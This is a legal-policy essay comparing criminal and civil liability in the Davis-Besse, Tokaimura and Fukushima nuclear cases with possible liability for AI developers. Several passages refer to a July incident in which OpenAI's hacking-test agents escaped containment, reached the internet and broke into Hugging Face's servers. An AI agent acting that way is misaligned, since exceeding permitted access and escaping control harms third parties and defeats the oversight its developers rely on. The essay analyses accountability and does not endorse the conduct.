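The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, set out the facts in *United States v. Geisen*, an opinion that the NRC (2010) attached to one of its filings. The reactor's lid was a dome of carbon steel 6.5 inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining underneath. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it so that operators could lower control rods into the core. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction but corrodes carbon steel. When a nozzle cracks, water escapes and turns to steam, leaving the acid on top of the lid. Water also leaked from joints above the lid, and for years staff blamed the joints for the deposits they saw.

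They could inspect the lid only when the reactor shut down for refuelling every two years, by pushing a camera through small openings around the edge. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer in charge of the 1996 inspection, suggested adding access doors, but the company never added them. By 2000 the deposits were so thick that the camera would not fit through five of the openings. Andrew Siemaszko, who ran that year's inspection, put a hold on restarting the reactor until the lid was clean. David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, lifted the hold, stating that staff would remove all the deposits before the restart, but they did not.

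In 2001 staff at a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles, which meant a nozzle could shoot out of the lid and let the coolant escape. In August the NRC told the owners of vulnerable plants to report how well they had inspected their lids. Any owner that did not plan a full inspection by 31 December had to explain why it was safe to wait. The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in April 2002.

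After the plant finally shut down in February, workers found five cracked nozzles and, largely by chance, a hole the size of a pineapple. At the hole, only the lining, about a quarter to three-eighths of an inch thick, had held in water at more than 130 times atmospheric pressure. It remains unclear how close the plant came to an accident, according to Claims Journal (2008).

### What staff told the NRC

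Siemaszko's first draft of the company's reply said that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles in 2000. Goyal questioned the figure because he knew how much acid had covered the lid. Siemaszko changed it to a "majority", and when a colleague asked what that meant, he said 90%. The letter of 4 September left out the percentage but stated that the narrow gap above the lid did not impede inspection. Goyal thought the letter exaggerated how thorough the inspections had been, but he eventually signed the internal approval sheet.

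The NRC was not satisfied, and in late September it urged the company to shut down early. Geisen then became more involved in the replies. On 3 October he told the NRC in a conference call that staff had inspected the whole lid. Later that month the company sent a table of each nozzle's condition, which Siemaszko had prepared at Geisen's request. A government expert witness later reviewed the inspection tapes and counted how many of the 69 nozzles were visible.

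| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it had viewed | Nozzles visible on the tapes | Visible well enough for the NRC's 2001 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The company's letter did not say how clearly staff had viewed each nozzle, so the last column alone does not prove that the company lied. But the company's argument depended on the 1996 figure. If nearly every nozzle had been sound in May 1996, no crack could be older than that. The company calculated that a crack would take seven and a half years to become dangerous, so the reactor could run safely until late 2003. If staff had properly seen only 28 nozzles, the other 41 could already have had cracks in 1996, and the calculation would not show that the reactor was safe until then.

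Geisen also wrote captions for photographs of the lid. In one, he wrote that staff had "verified" that a pile of acid was neither active nor wet, although nobody had checked. In November he showed NRC staff parts of the tapes. One NRC employee later testified that Geisen had skipped the worst sections and declined to show the 2000 tape because it was "even worse". Geisen testified that he had shown all of the 1996 tape.

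Some NRC staff recommended shutting the plant immediately, but senior officials overruled them and agreed to let it run until 16 February, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The NRC later said it would never have agreed if it had known the state of the lid. The company had gained less than seven weeks, and Geisen's lawyer, quoted in The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*, argued that hiding a serious danger for so short a time "contradicts logic". But Geisen's supervisor gave the jury a motive, testifying that stopping partway through a fuel cycle would have reduced the plant's efficiency for decades, cost money and spoiled everyone's Christmas.

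### The settlement and the trials

In January 2006 FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company agreed to pay $28 million in exchange for deferred prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements on its behalf. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the penalty reflected the revenue from delaying the inspection. The NRC had already fined the company $5.45 million.

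On the same day, prosecutors announced charges against Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the replies. They used a general federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully deceive a federal agency about something material. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. Goyal and three other employees avoided trial by signing agreements like the company's. Prosecutors had offered Geisen one too, but he would have had to admit that he had deliberately caused false statements, and he refused.

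In October 2007 a jury convicted Geisen on three of five counts and acquitted Cook. Geisen received four months of home confinement with an electronic tag, three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine (Department of Justice, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*, 2008). In August 2008 a second jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts and acquitted him on two. He received three years of probation and a $4,500 fine, and could not work in the nuclear industry before February 2012 without his probation officer's approval (NRC, 2009).

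Geisen admitted the statements were false, so his trial was mostly about whether he knew that when he made them. He said he had relied in good faith on Siemaszko and others. The prosecution pointed to Goyal's emails warning him about the lid, the hold Geisen had lifted in 2000, and an NRC investigator who said Geisen had admitted watching the tapes in August 2001.

The judge also told the jurors that they could convict Geisen if he knew that the statements were very probably false and deliberately avoided finding out. This is deliberate ignorance, also called wilful blindness, which the nonprofit LASST alleges against OpenAI. But the judge added that "carelessness, or negligence, or foolishness" was not enough. Geisen argued on appeal that the instruction could still confuse jurors, since they had heard a great deal about how carelessly he had prepared the letters. The Sixth Circuit disagreed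 and upheld his conviction, with one judge dissenting in part. On the same day, Judge Gibbons (2010) upheld the other engineer's conviction in *United States v. Siemaszko*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Geisen's case.

### The licensing board's different finding

The NRC can bar people from the industry without a criminal trial. It ordered five-year bans for Siemaszko, Geisen and two other managers, and a one-year ban for Goyal, according to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*. Geisen's ban took effect immediately in January 2006. He asked for a hearing before a licensing board, a panel of three administrative judges, but the NRC postponed it because of the criminal case.

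In 2009 two of the three judges set the ban aside. They found the evidence insufficient even under the civil standard of proof, which required only that Geisen more likely than not knew his statements were false. The majority gave no weight to the investigator's record of an interview with Geisen, because it conflicted with other evidence of what Geisen had been doing that August. The third judge thought that documents Geisen had read or approved were proof that he knew. The NRC's commissioners upheld the majority in 2010 but said the case could plausibly have gone the other way (NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011)).

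The board's decision did not cancel the conviction, and its benefit to Geisen was limited. He had already been out of the industry for more than three and a half years, and his probation kept him out until 2011. It is troubling that a jury and a specialist panel considered almost the same statements but reached opposite conclusions about Geisen's state of mind, even though the panel's test was easier to meet. The commissioners later told their staff to review how the agency's penalties and criminal prosecutions affect each other (Vietti-Cook (2010), in *Staff Requirements*).

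Geisen's employer had agreed to pay his legal costs unless it decided he had committed deliberate misconduct, but he had to serve the home confinement himself.

### The personal duties of nuclear staff

Several federal rules apply to people who work at American nuclear plants, and some of them make individuals responsible as well as companies.

- What a company tells the NRC must be complete and accurate in all material respects (10 CFR 50.9). A company can break this rule through an honest mistake.
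- Employees and contractors must not commit "deliberate misconduct" (10 CFR 50.5). This includes giving the NRC information that they know to be materially wrong or incomplete, and intentionally doing something that they know would make the company break the rules.
- Companies must report serious defects (10 CFR Part 21). They normally have 60 days to evaluate a possible defect. If it could create a substantial safety hazard, a director or responsible officer must make sure that the NRC hears of it within two days of receiving the information. An officer who knowingly and consciously fails to do so may have to pay a civil penalty personally.
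- Anyone who operates a reactor's controls needs a personal licence (10 CFR Part 55). The NRC tests applicants, checks that they are medically fit and can later revoke the licence. Engineers such as Geisen, who do not touch the controls, need no licence.
- Under section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act, wilfully breaking many of the NRC's rules is a crime, with a sentence of up to two years. There is a separate offence for people who build reactors or supply their parts. They commit it if they knowingly and wilfully break a safety rule and seriously impair a basic component, or would have done so if nobody had noticed.

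The criminal provisions and the ban on deliberate misconduct all depend on what the person knew. A licensing board emphasised this in a later case, in which the NRC accused Joseph Shea, an executive at the Tennessee Valley Authority, of helping to punish an employee for raising safety concerns. According to *Nuclear Employer Alert*, the board held that the issue was what Shea actually knew, not what a reasonable person should have known. In Britain, by contrast, an engineer can commit an offence by failing to take reasonable care.

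Prosecutors charged the Davis-Besse engineers with making false statements to the NRC, not with letting the lid corrode. The missing access doors, the lifted hold and the years of blaming leaky joints would have been the main evidence in a negligence case, but prosecutors needed them only to show what the engineers knew when they wrote to the NRC. If Geisen had lifted the hold through poor judgement but described the lid honestly in 2001, he would have committed no crime under § 1001, however dangerous the lid was.

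### What AI engineers and executives face

AI engineers have hardly any duties like these. They don't need a licence, although Choi is willing to treat them as professionals. No federal agency can bar them from the industry, and prosecutors would have to use general criminal laws, most of which require proof of a guilty state of mind.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would be hard to apply to the July breach. Its main offences require someone to intentionally break into a computer, or to knowingly send it harmful code with intent to cause damage. OpenAI's staff did not connect their agents with the attack on Hugging Face until it had ended. An engineer who watched agents break into another company's servers and deliberately let them continue would be in a much worse position. An engineer who strongly suspected a break-in and avoided looking at the logs might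 be too, since a jury could treat that as deliberate ignorance.

An AI engineer who lied to a federal agency could face the same charge as Geisen, because § 1001 is not limited to nuclear power. State AI laws are milder. Under California's SB 53, the company pays the civil fine for a false statement about catastrophic risk, and statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. New York's RAISE Act also relies on civil penalties, but an existing New York law makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing it contains a false statement, and this could apply to a report required by the RAISE Act.

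Executives can also be guilty of concealment. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a government investigation and hiding a felony. Hackers had copied data on about 57 million people, and Sullivan had arranged to pay them $100,000 and have them sign confidentiality agreements. The Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Uber's security at the time, did not learn of the theft for about a year. Like the engineers, Sullivan received probation. Prosecutors charged him with hiding the breach, so they did not have to prove that he had carelessly let the hackers in.

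OpenAI's staff had less opportunity to commit this kind of crime before the July breach, because no regulator asked them to explain why it was safe to restart the hacking tests on 7 July. Staff who have no duty to answer such questions can take the same risk without lying. If OpenAI's staff had needed permission, and an engineer who knew about the message board had written that no agent had ever reached the internet, that engineer would have been in much the same position as Geisen.

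### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida is trying to use criminal law more directly. On 21 April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. Phoenix Ikner is charged with killing two people and injuring six (Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026)). Prosecutors had read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, and Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot gave Ikner tactical advice about weapons, timing and location.

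The investigation relies on the law of accomplices. The Florida Attorney General's Office says that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier said ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. The state has demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and the employees who work on ChatGPT. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility, and said it had proactively shared information with the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

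Uthmeier's theory has a serious weakness because Florida law requires an accomplice to intend the crime, and ChatGPT is not a person who can be guilty of anything. The state would normally have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent, but its announcement does not allege that any employee knew about the conversations before the shooting. Prosecutors might instead try manslaughter by "culpable negligence", which in Florida means a reckless disregard for human life. They would then need evidence that people at OpenAI knew ChatGPT was likely to help killers and released it anyway. OpenAI would also argue that the shooter's own decision to kill broke the chain of causation. In related civil suits, it has argued that it is not liable when criminals use factual information from a chatbot (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

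In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described criminal charges as only possible. By then Uthmeier had also proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). Such a law could remove the need to find a guilty employee. It would also punish the company and its shareholders more than the people who made the decisions.

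### Dean Baker's argument

The economist Dean Baker wants AI executives to fear prison. In *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026), republished by Resilience, he calls criminal liability "the simplest route" to controlling AI. He argues that these executives know their products are dangerous and take the risk for money, and that existing laws are adequate if prosecutors will use them. He would welcome sensible regulation but does not trust the present federal government to provide it or to prosecute fairly, so he looks to the states.

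His own examples suggest that existing laws would work only some of the time. In one, an AI system hacks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. A state could consider manslaughter charges if executives had ignored specific warnings, but knowing that AI was dangerous in general would not be enough. In another, a system breaks into a bank's computers and ruins its records beyond repair. Nobody dies, so manslaughter does not apply, and the hacking laws would require proof that a person intended the break-in or knew it was happening.

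The comparison with drunk driving is more useful as a proposal for a new law. A drunk driver commits a crime even if he gets home safely, because legislators have set a blood alcohol limit. They could similarly make it a crime to knowingly run hacking agents without isolating or monitoring them. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, or wait for one to happen.

American law sometimes goes further and punishes executives who did not know about a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president who had the authority to keep rats out of a food warehouse and had not done so. He was fined $250. No AI statute creates an offence like this, and it would be harsh to imprison someone on that basis when experts disagree about what precautions an AI developer should take.

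### Whether prosecution makes people conceal

Critics of proposals like Baker's usually reply that people who fear prosecution hide their mistakes. Claims Journal reported that, after Siemaszko's conviction, a defence lawyer predicted nuclear workers would be less willing to raise concerns. Siemaszko had tried to stop the reactor restarting with a dirty lid in 2000. Goyal had repeatedly questioned the company's claims, but lost a year of his career for going along with them. The prosecutors charged no senior executive. An engineer could reasonably conclude that signing any document is dangerous.

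But staff first misled the NRC because their superiors were pressing them to keep the plant running, not because they feared prosecution. The truth would probably have forced an early shutdown, but it would not have exposed them to a criminal charge, because a corroded lid was not a crime. The threat of prosecution for false statements gave them a reason to be honest, though evidently not a strong enough one.

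Siemaszko's history as a whistleblower is also less clear than his lawyer's prediction implies. After the company fired him, he complained that it had punished him for raising concerns. The Department of Justice's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008) reports that the Department of Labor investigated and dismissed the complaint. An investigator testified that Siemaszko had admitted lying to the NRC. Engineers who read only the headlines might still have drawn the lesson his lawyer feared.

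The reply is stronger once someone has already lied, because correcting a false statement can amount to a confession. A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting people who correct a statement before anyone relies on it. The reply is also stronger against laws that punish carelessness. If letting the lid corrode had been a crime, Siemaszko and Geisen would have had a personal reason to hide the deposits as well as a commercial one. American aviation regulators make a similar distinction when they excuse pilots who report honest mistakes but not those who break the rules deliberately.

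The case shows how much a prosecution for lying depends on evidence the company has kept. The hole exposed the false statements, and the jurors could compare them with tapes of three inspections. An AI developer may decide for itself how long to keep its agents' logs. Destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, but a company that routinely deletes them before anyone expects an investigation has probably committed no crime. The case cannot show how many other engineers told the truth or kept quiet because they feared prosecution.

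## Tokaimura and Fukushima: prosecutions for professional negligence in Japan

In Japan, carelessness at work is a crime if it kills or injures someone. Article 211 of the Penal Code sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant lied, was reckless or meant any harm. Six employees of a fuel company pleaded guilty to this charge after the Tokaimura nuclear accident of 1999, but the courts convicted none of the executives who faced it over the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011.

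### The offence

*東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), the criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda's comment on the Fukushima case, explains that the offence involves a duty to foresee harm and a duty to avoid it. A defendant is guilty only if an ordinary person could have foreseen the harm and some precaution could have prevented it. Judges consider the two duties together, weighing the value of the activity, the seriousness of the possible harm, how foreseeable it was and how much care the public expects. Therefore, the more burdensome a precaution is, the more clearly foreseeable the harm must have been for the law to require it.

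This resembles the Hand formula, but prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. They must also identify a specific precaution the defendant should have taken, which British prosecutors do not have to do under the 1974 Act. Only individuals can commit the offence, so prosecutors can charge companies only under other laws.

Senior managers are hard to convict. In 2005 a commuter train took a curve too fast and derailed, killing 106 people and injuring about 500. The prosecution argued that leaders of the railway, JR West, should have installed automatic brakes there, since anyone knows that a speeding train may derail. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2017 as too general. No law had required such brakes on curves, most other railways had not installed them, and nobody at JR West had thought this curve more dangerous than others. Industry custom seems to have helped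 these defendants more than it helped the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Some Japanese scholars have argued that a vague sense of unease should be enough to require precautions. This theory gained support from the mid-1960s, when industrial pollution was harming many people. According to Maeda, the lawyers prosecuting the Fukushima executives relied on essentially this theory, and the courts rejected it.

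### The Tokaimura accident

JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, prepared nuclear fuel at Tokaimura, about 120 km northeast of Tokyo. On 30 September 1999 two workers, Hisashi Ouchi and Masato Shinohara, used buckets to pour uranium solution into a tank, skipping several steps of the government-approved procedure. The tank then held enough uranium to start a chain reaction, which continued on and off for about 20 hours. Ouchi died in December and Shinohara the following April. The World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* reports that 119 people received a dose above one millisievert, but that only the doses of Ouchi, Shinohara and a third worker exceeded the permissible limits.

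In March 2003 the Mito District Court convicted six JCO employees of professional negligence, as The Japan Times (2003) reported. The judges gave Kenzo Koshijima, who had run the plant, a three-year prison sentence, suspended for five years, and fined him 500,000 yen. His five colleagues received suspended terms of two to three years. The court fined JCO 1 million yen, then about $8,500, half of it for breaking the law on nuclear reactors. The judge said the company deserved the maximum penalty, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a campaign group. JCO suffered more from losing its licence, after which it closed its manufacturing division.

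Foreseeability caused little difficulty in this case because all six defendants had pleaded guilty and JCO had abandoned an approved procedure meant to keep the uranium safe. The court held that the defendants had failed to ensure that the workers received proper safety training. It rejected the argument that government inspectors shared the blame.

But the judge gave shorter sentences than prosecutors wanted because JCO's past and present executives were equally responsible for the poor procedures. CNIC objected that the court should then have explained what else had caused the accident. The result looks odd, since the six defendants received shorter sentences because of the failings of people who were not on trial.

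### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In July 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along a long stretch of Japan's Pacific coast and cause a large tsunami. It put the chance at about 20% within 30 years, or 6% for any particular part of the stretch. This included the sea off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. Five months earlier, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published the standard method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants, which assumed that no such earthquake would start there.

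In 2006 the regulator told nuclear operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO had an affiliate apply the engineers' method to the earthquake that the government body had described. In spring 2008 the affiliate calculated that the tsunami would reach 15.707 metres above the local reference level. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above that level, and TEPCO had planned for a tsunami of less than 6 metres.

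According to the Tokyo High Court's account in a later shareholders' suit over the accident, TEPCO's tsunami engineers briefed Sakae Muto, the deputy head of its nuclear division, for more than an hour and a half on 10 June 2008. The figure surprised everyone from outside the team. The engineers explained that keeping the water out might require a 10-metre wall on top of the 10-metre-high ground. Muto asked about the reliability of the estimate and the permits for a breakwater. That summer he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the government body's view before TEPCO committed to any construction. He told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, in August.

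Another company, Japan Atomic Power, used the same 2002 evaluation to plan tsunami defences at its Tokai plant. Some of its staff asked why TEPCO was putting the problem off, but the company eventually agreed to TEPCO's approach. By September 2009, Japan Atomic Power had raised an embankment and fitted some waterproof doors. In February 2009, a TEPCO manager told a meeting attended by top executives that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, but nobody asked what the figure was based on.

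On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the plant site, which was 10 metres above sea level. Reactors 1 to 3 lost the power they needed for cooling, their cores were damaged, and hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings. TEPCO had given the regulator the 2008 estimate only four days before the earthquake.

### Indictment and acquittal

Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, citing insufficient evidence, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case* (2019). A panel of citizens chosen by lot can overrule such a decision, and a court then appoints lawyers to act as prosecutors. On 29 February 2016 the court-appointed lawyers indicted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata. Six weeks later another citizens' panel (2016) agreed with prosecutors that five lower-ranking people at TEPCO and the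 regulator should not face charges.

The indictment covered 13 people injured in the explosions and 44 who died because of the evacuation. Most of the dead were hospital patients or care home residents who had endured long journeys and waits. According to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*, the trial began in June 2017 and the appointed lawyers asked for five-year sentences. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him.

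On 5 March 2025, in *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro. The prosecuting lawyers had to show that the executives could have recognised a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground level. The court accepted the lower courts' view that the 2002 evaluation did not establish such a possibility. The government body had offered little positive evidence for treating the whole stretch of coast alike and had rated the evaluation's reliability as fairly low. Other agencies and local governments had not fully adopted the evaluation.

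This reasoning is open to criticism. In 2004 the Society of Civil Engineers' committee asked six seismologists how much weight they gave to the idea that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the stretch, and their answers averaged 60%. It seems strange to call a danger unforeseeable when experts, on average, thought it more likely than not to exist. But the answers did not show how soon an earthquake might come or whether it would flood this plant.

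### Whether TEPCO had to stop the reactors

The prosecuting lawyers could not prove that TEPCO would have finished a sea wall or other defences before March 2011. They argued instead that TEPCO should have shut the reactors down until the work was complete, so the courts asked whether the executives had known enough that they should have ordered a shutdown. The courts did not find that a shutdown was the only way to protect the plant from a tsunami.

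The High Court had called a shutdown a "heavy" choice for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity. In the shareholders' suit, the judges noted that stopping Fukushima Daiichi for this reason would also have meant stopping its sister plant, Fukushima Daini. The two plants met about 23% of demand in TEPCO's area. Nuclear fuel cost TEPCO at most 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, while fuel for its coal, oil and gas plants cost at least 6.9 yen. At those prices, replacing the two plants' output would have cost roughly 400 billion yen a year.

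A rough calculation with the Hand formula shows why the choice of precaution matters. The assumed cost of a flood in the table is 13.3 trillion yen, the amount the district court awarded in the shareholders' suit.

| Source of the estimate | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 evaluation, if every such earthquake off Fukushima flooded the plant | 1 in 500 | 27 billion yen |
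| Analysis for TEPCO, finished just after the accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 billion yen |
| Analysis for TEPCO, 2004 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 billion yen |

A shutdown costs far more than the expected loss in every row, even under a British test that multiplied that loss by ten. Flood defences lasting decades could easily have been worth building on the first estimate, but hardly on the last. The judges did not make this calculation, and the first row exaggerates the risk because many such earthquakes would not have flooded the plant. Still, on these figures, TEPCO's executives seem to have had a much better excuse for keeping the reactors running than for delaying the defences.

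In a separate opinion, Supreme Court judge Koichi Kusano wrote that the prosecuting lawyers might have overlooked a better charge. TEPCO should have promptly reported the 2008 estimate to the government, he argued, but it waited more than two years and ten months. The government could then have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and inspectors could not have approved a restart until that work was finished, so all the threatened reactors might have been shut down when the tsunami came. Kusano agreed with the acquittals because nobody had charged the executives with failing to report the estimate.

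Reporting would have burdened TEPCO very little, so under the courts' approach a duty to report would have required much less foresight than a duty to shut down the plant. But Kusano conceded that it was uncertain whether the government would have issued the order. In 2002 the regulator had asked TEPCO to calculate a tsunami based on the new evaluation. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and the regulator later let the company deal with the evaluation through long-term research.

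### The shareholders' suit

In 2012 TEPCO shareholders sued five former executives on the company's behalf, claiming they had breached their duty of care as directors. Any damages would go to TEPCO rather than to people who had lost their homes. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them (Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and the former president, Masataka Shimizu) to pay 13.321 trillion yen, which Fortune (2022) put at $97 billion. The award consisted of 7.083 trillion yen for compensating victims, 4.623 trillion for decontamination and 1.615 trillion for decommissioning the plant and treating contaminated water. The fifth, Akio Komori, avoided liability because the judges were not convinced he could have prevented the accident after his duty to act arose in mid-2010.

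The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in June 2025. It required enough evidence of danger to justify a shutdown both to people who depended on the electricity and to people who feared an accident. In its view, if the danger was clear enough to demand immediate action, running the reactors while protective works were built would have been unacceptable. The court did not require the directors to have foreseen a tsunami as large as the real one, because any flood above the plant's 10-metre ground level could have cut the power.

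This reasoning leaves little room for precautions between doing nothing and shutting down. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight within about two years. The judges replied that engineers of the time would have started with sea walls, and that nobody could guarantee the work would be finished before a tsunami came. That is true, but an operator can reasonably run a plant for two years at a risk it would not accept for 30. Japan Atomic Power made some similar improvements in less than a year, although the court considered them inadequate.

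The judges also relied on the fact that TEPCO's engineers had felt no urgency. The engineers had recommended defences mainly because they expected the experts reviewing the plant for the regulator to insist on them. But a manager who hears that reviewers will probably demand a sea wall has still learned something about the risk.

The criminal investigation also affected the evidence. A TEPCO manager told prosecutors that top executives had approved tsunami measures at a meeting in February 2008. The High Court rejected this part of his statement, partly because he had been under suspicion himself and may have wanted to reduce his own responsibility.

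Shareholders need less proof than prosecutors, so the High Court's decision suggests that the acquittals did not depend only on the strict criminal standard. But the district court had reached the opposite conclusion on much the same evidence. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the reversal "logically flawed". He argued that nobody can predict earthquakes even now, so by the court's reasoning no director could ever be liable (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The judges partly anticipated this objection by saying that, after Fukushima, the law should require less specific foresight and hold nuclear directors to a stricter standard. The shareholders said they would appeal.

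### Payment without proof of fault

Victims did not need to prove any of this, because Article 3 of Japan's Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes the operator strictly liable for damage caused by running a reactor. The Act makes an exception for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government did not apply it to TEPCO. By September 2021, the company had agreed to pay victims about 7.1 trillion yen. People dissatisfied with its offers have sued for more. In January 2026, the Supreme Court made eight judgments final in suits by about 1,900 people, according to a list published by the education ministry (MEXT, 2026).

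The Act makes operators strictly liable, so a victim has to prove only that the accident caused the loss and how large the loss was. The High Court explained that the Act does this because victims might otherwise struggle to prove fault. It refused to extend the rule to directors, who are liable only if they were personally careless. The criminal trial considered what three people could have foreseen, and the shareholders' suit considered whether five directors had failed in their duty to the company. TEPCO could therefore owe trillions of yen even though no final judgment held anyone at the company to blame.

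This arrangement has worked much better for victims than a negligence claim based on the tsunami estimate would have. Their claims against the government did depend on fault, and in June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state was not liable (JAIF). In another case, the Tokyo High Court (2024) held that the accident might have happened even if regulators had used their powers, whether or not they could have foreseen the tsunami. That ruling also casts some doubt on Kusano's argument.

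TEPCO could not afford the compensation alone, so the state advanced much of the money. Japan's Board of Audit reported in November 2026 that the state will not recover it until the 2050 financial year at the earliest, or 15 years later than that if TEPCO's share price stays the same (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度*, 2026). Despite the compensation, more than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes in May 2026 (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔*, 2026).

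### Warnings inside an AI laboratory

TEPCO's tsunami estimate resembles the warnings inside OpenAI before the July breach in some ways. At both companies, staff knew about a danger that leaders did not fully understand, and work continued while the company investigated. The TEPCO executives who did not ask about the 14-metre tsunami had much in common with OpenAI leaders who did not know what the agents' message board meant.

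TEPCO's warning was a calculation, based on a disputed theory, about an earthquake that nobody had recorded off Fukushima, whereas OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet and take over the package service. A closer nuclear equivalent to OpenAI's situation would be a plant that had flooded twice in two months. OpenAI would therefore find it much harder to deny a "realistic possibility" of another escape.

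Stopping would also have been a far smaller burden for OpenAI than for TEPCO. If a Japanese court required less foresight for less burdensome precautions, it would require much less to find that a company should have delayed a hacking test by a few weeks. OpenAI could have added monitors in that time, whereas TEPCO needed years to build a sea wall. Even so, prosecutors could not have charged anyone under Article 211 over the Hugging Face breach, because nobody died or was injured.

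TEPCO is a closer comparison when a laboratory's researchers predict something that no agent has yet done. Suppose they estimate a 6% chance that a planned model will help cause a catastrophe, but other experts dispute their method and no regulator has accepted it. If the catastrophe happened, executives who had ordered further study and continued training could defend themselves much as Muto did. Their defense might be weaker, though, if they could have tested the prediction in a controlled experiment, which TEPCO could not do with its estimate.

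If an engineer switched off a required monitor to save time and an agent then killed a patient, the engineer's position would be closer to that of the JCO employees, because prosecutors could point to a written rule and the person who broke it. Article 211 may therefore be easier to use against staff who ignore a procedure than against the executives who decide how much risk to take, although two nuclear cases and a railway accident are not much evidence.

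Kusano's proposed duty to report would make it easier to hold those executives liable, since they would only have had to pass on a warning, not judge whether it was right. But his argument also depends on a government that can order repairs and on inspections that would keep the reactors off until the repairs were complete. California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to report some internal risks to the state, but they do not have to stop work while officials read the reports.
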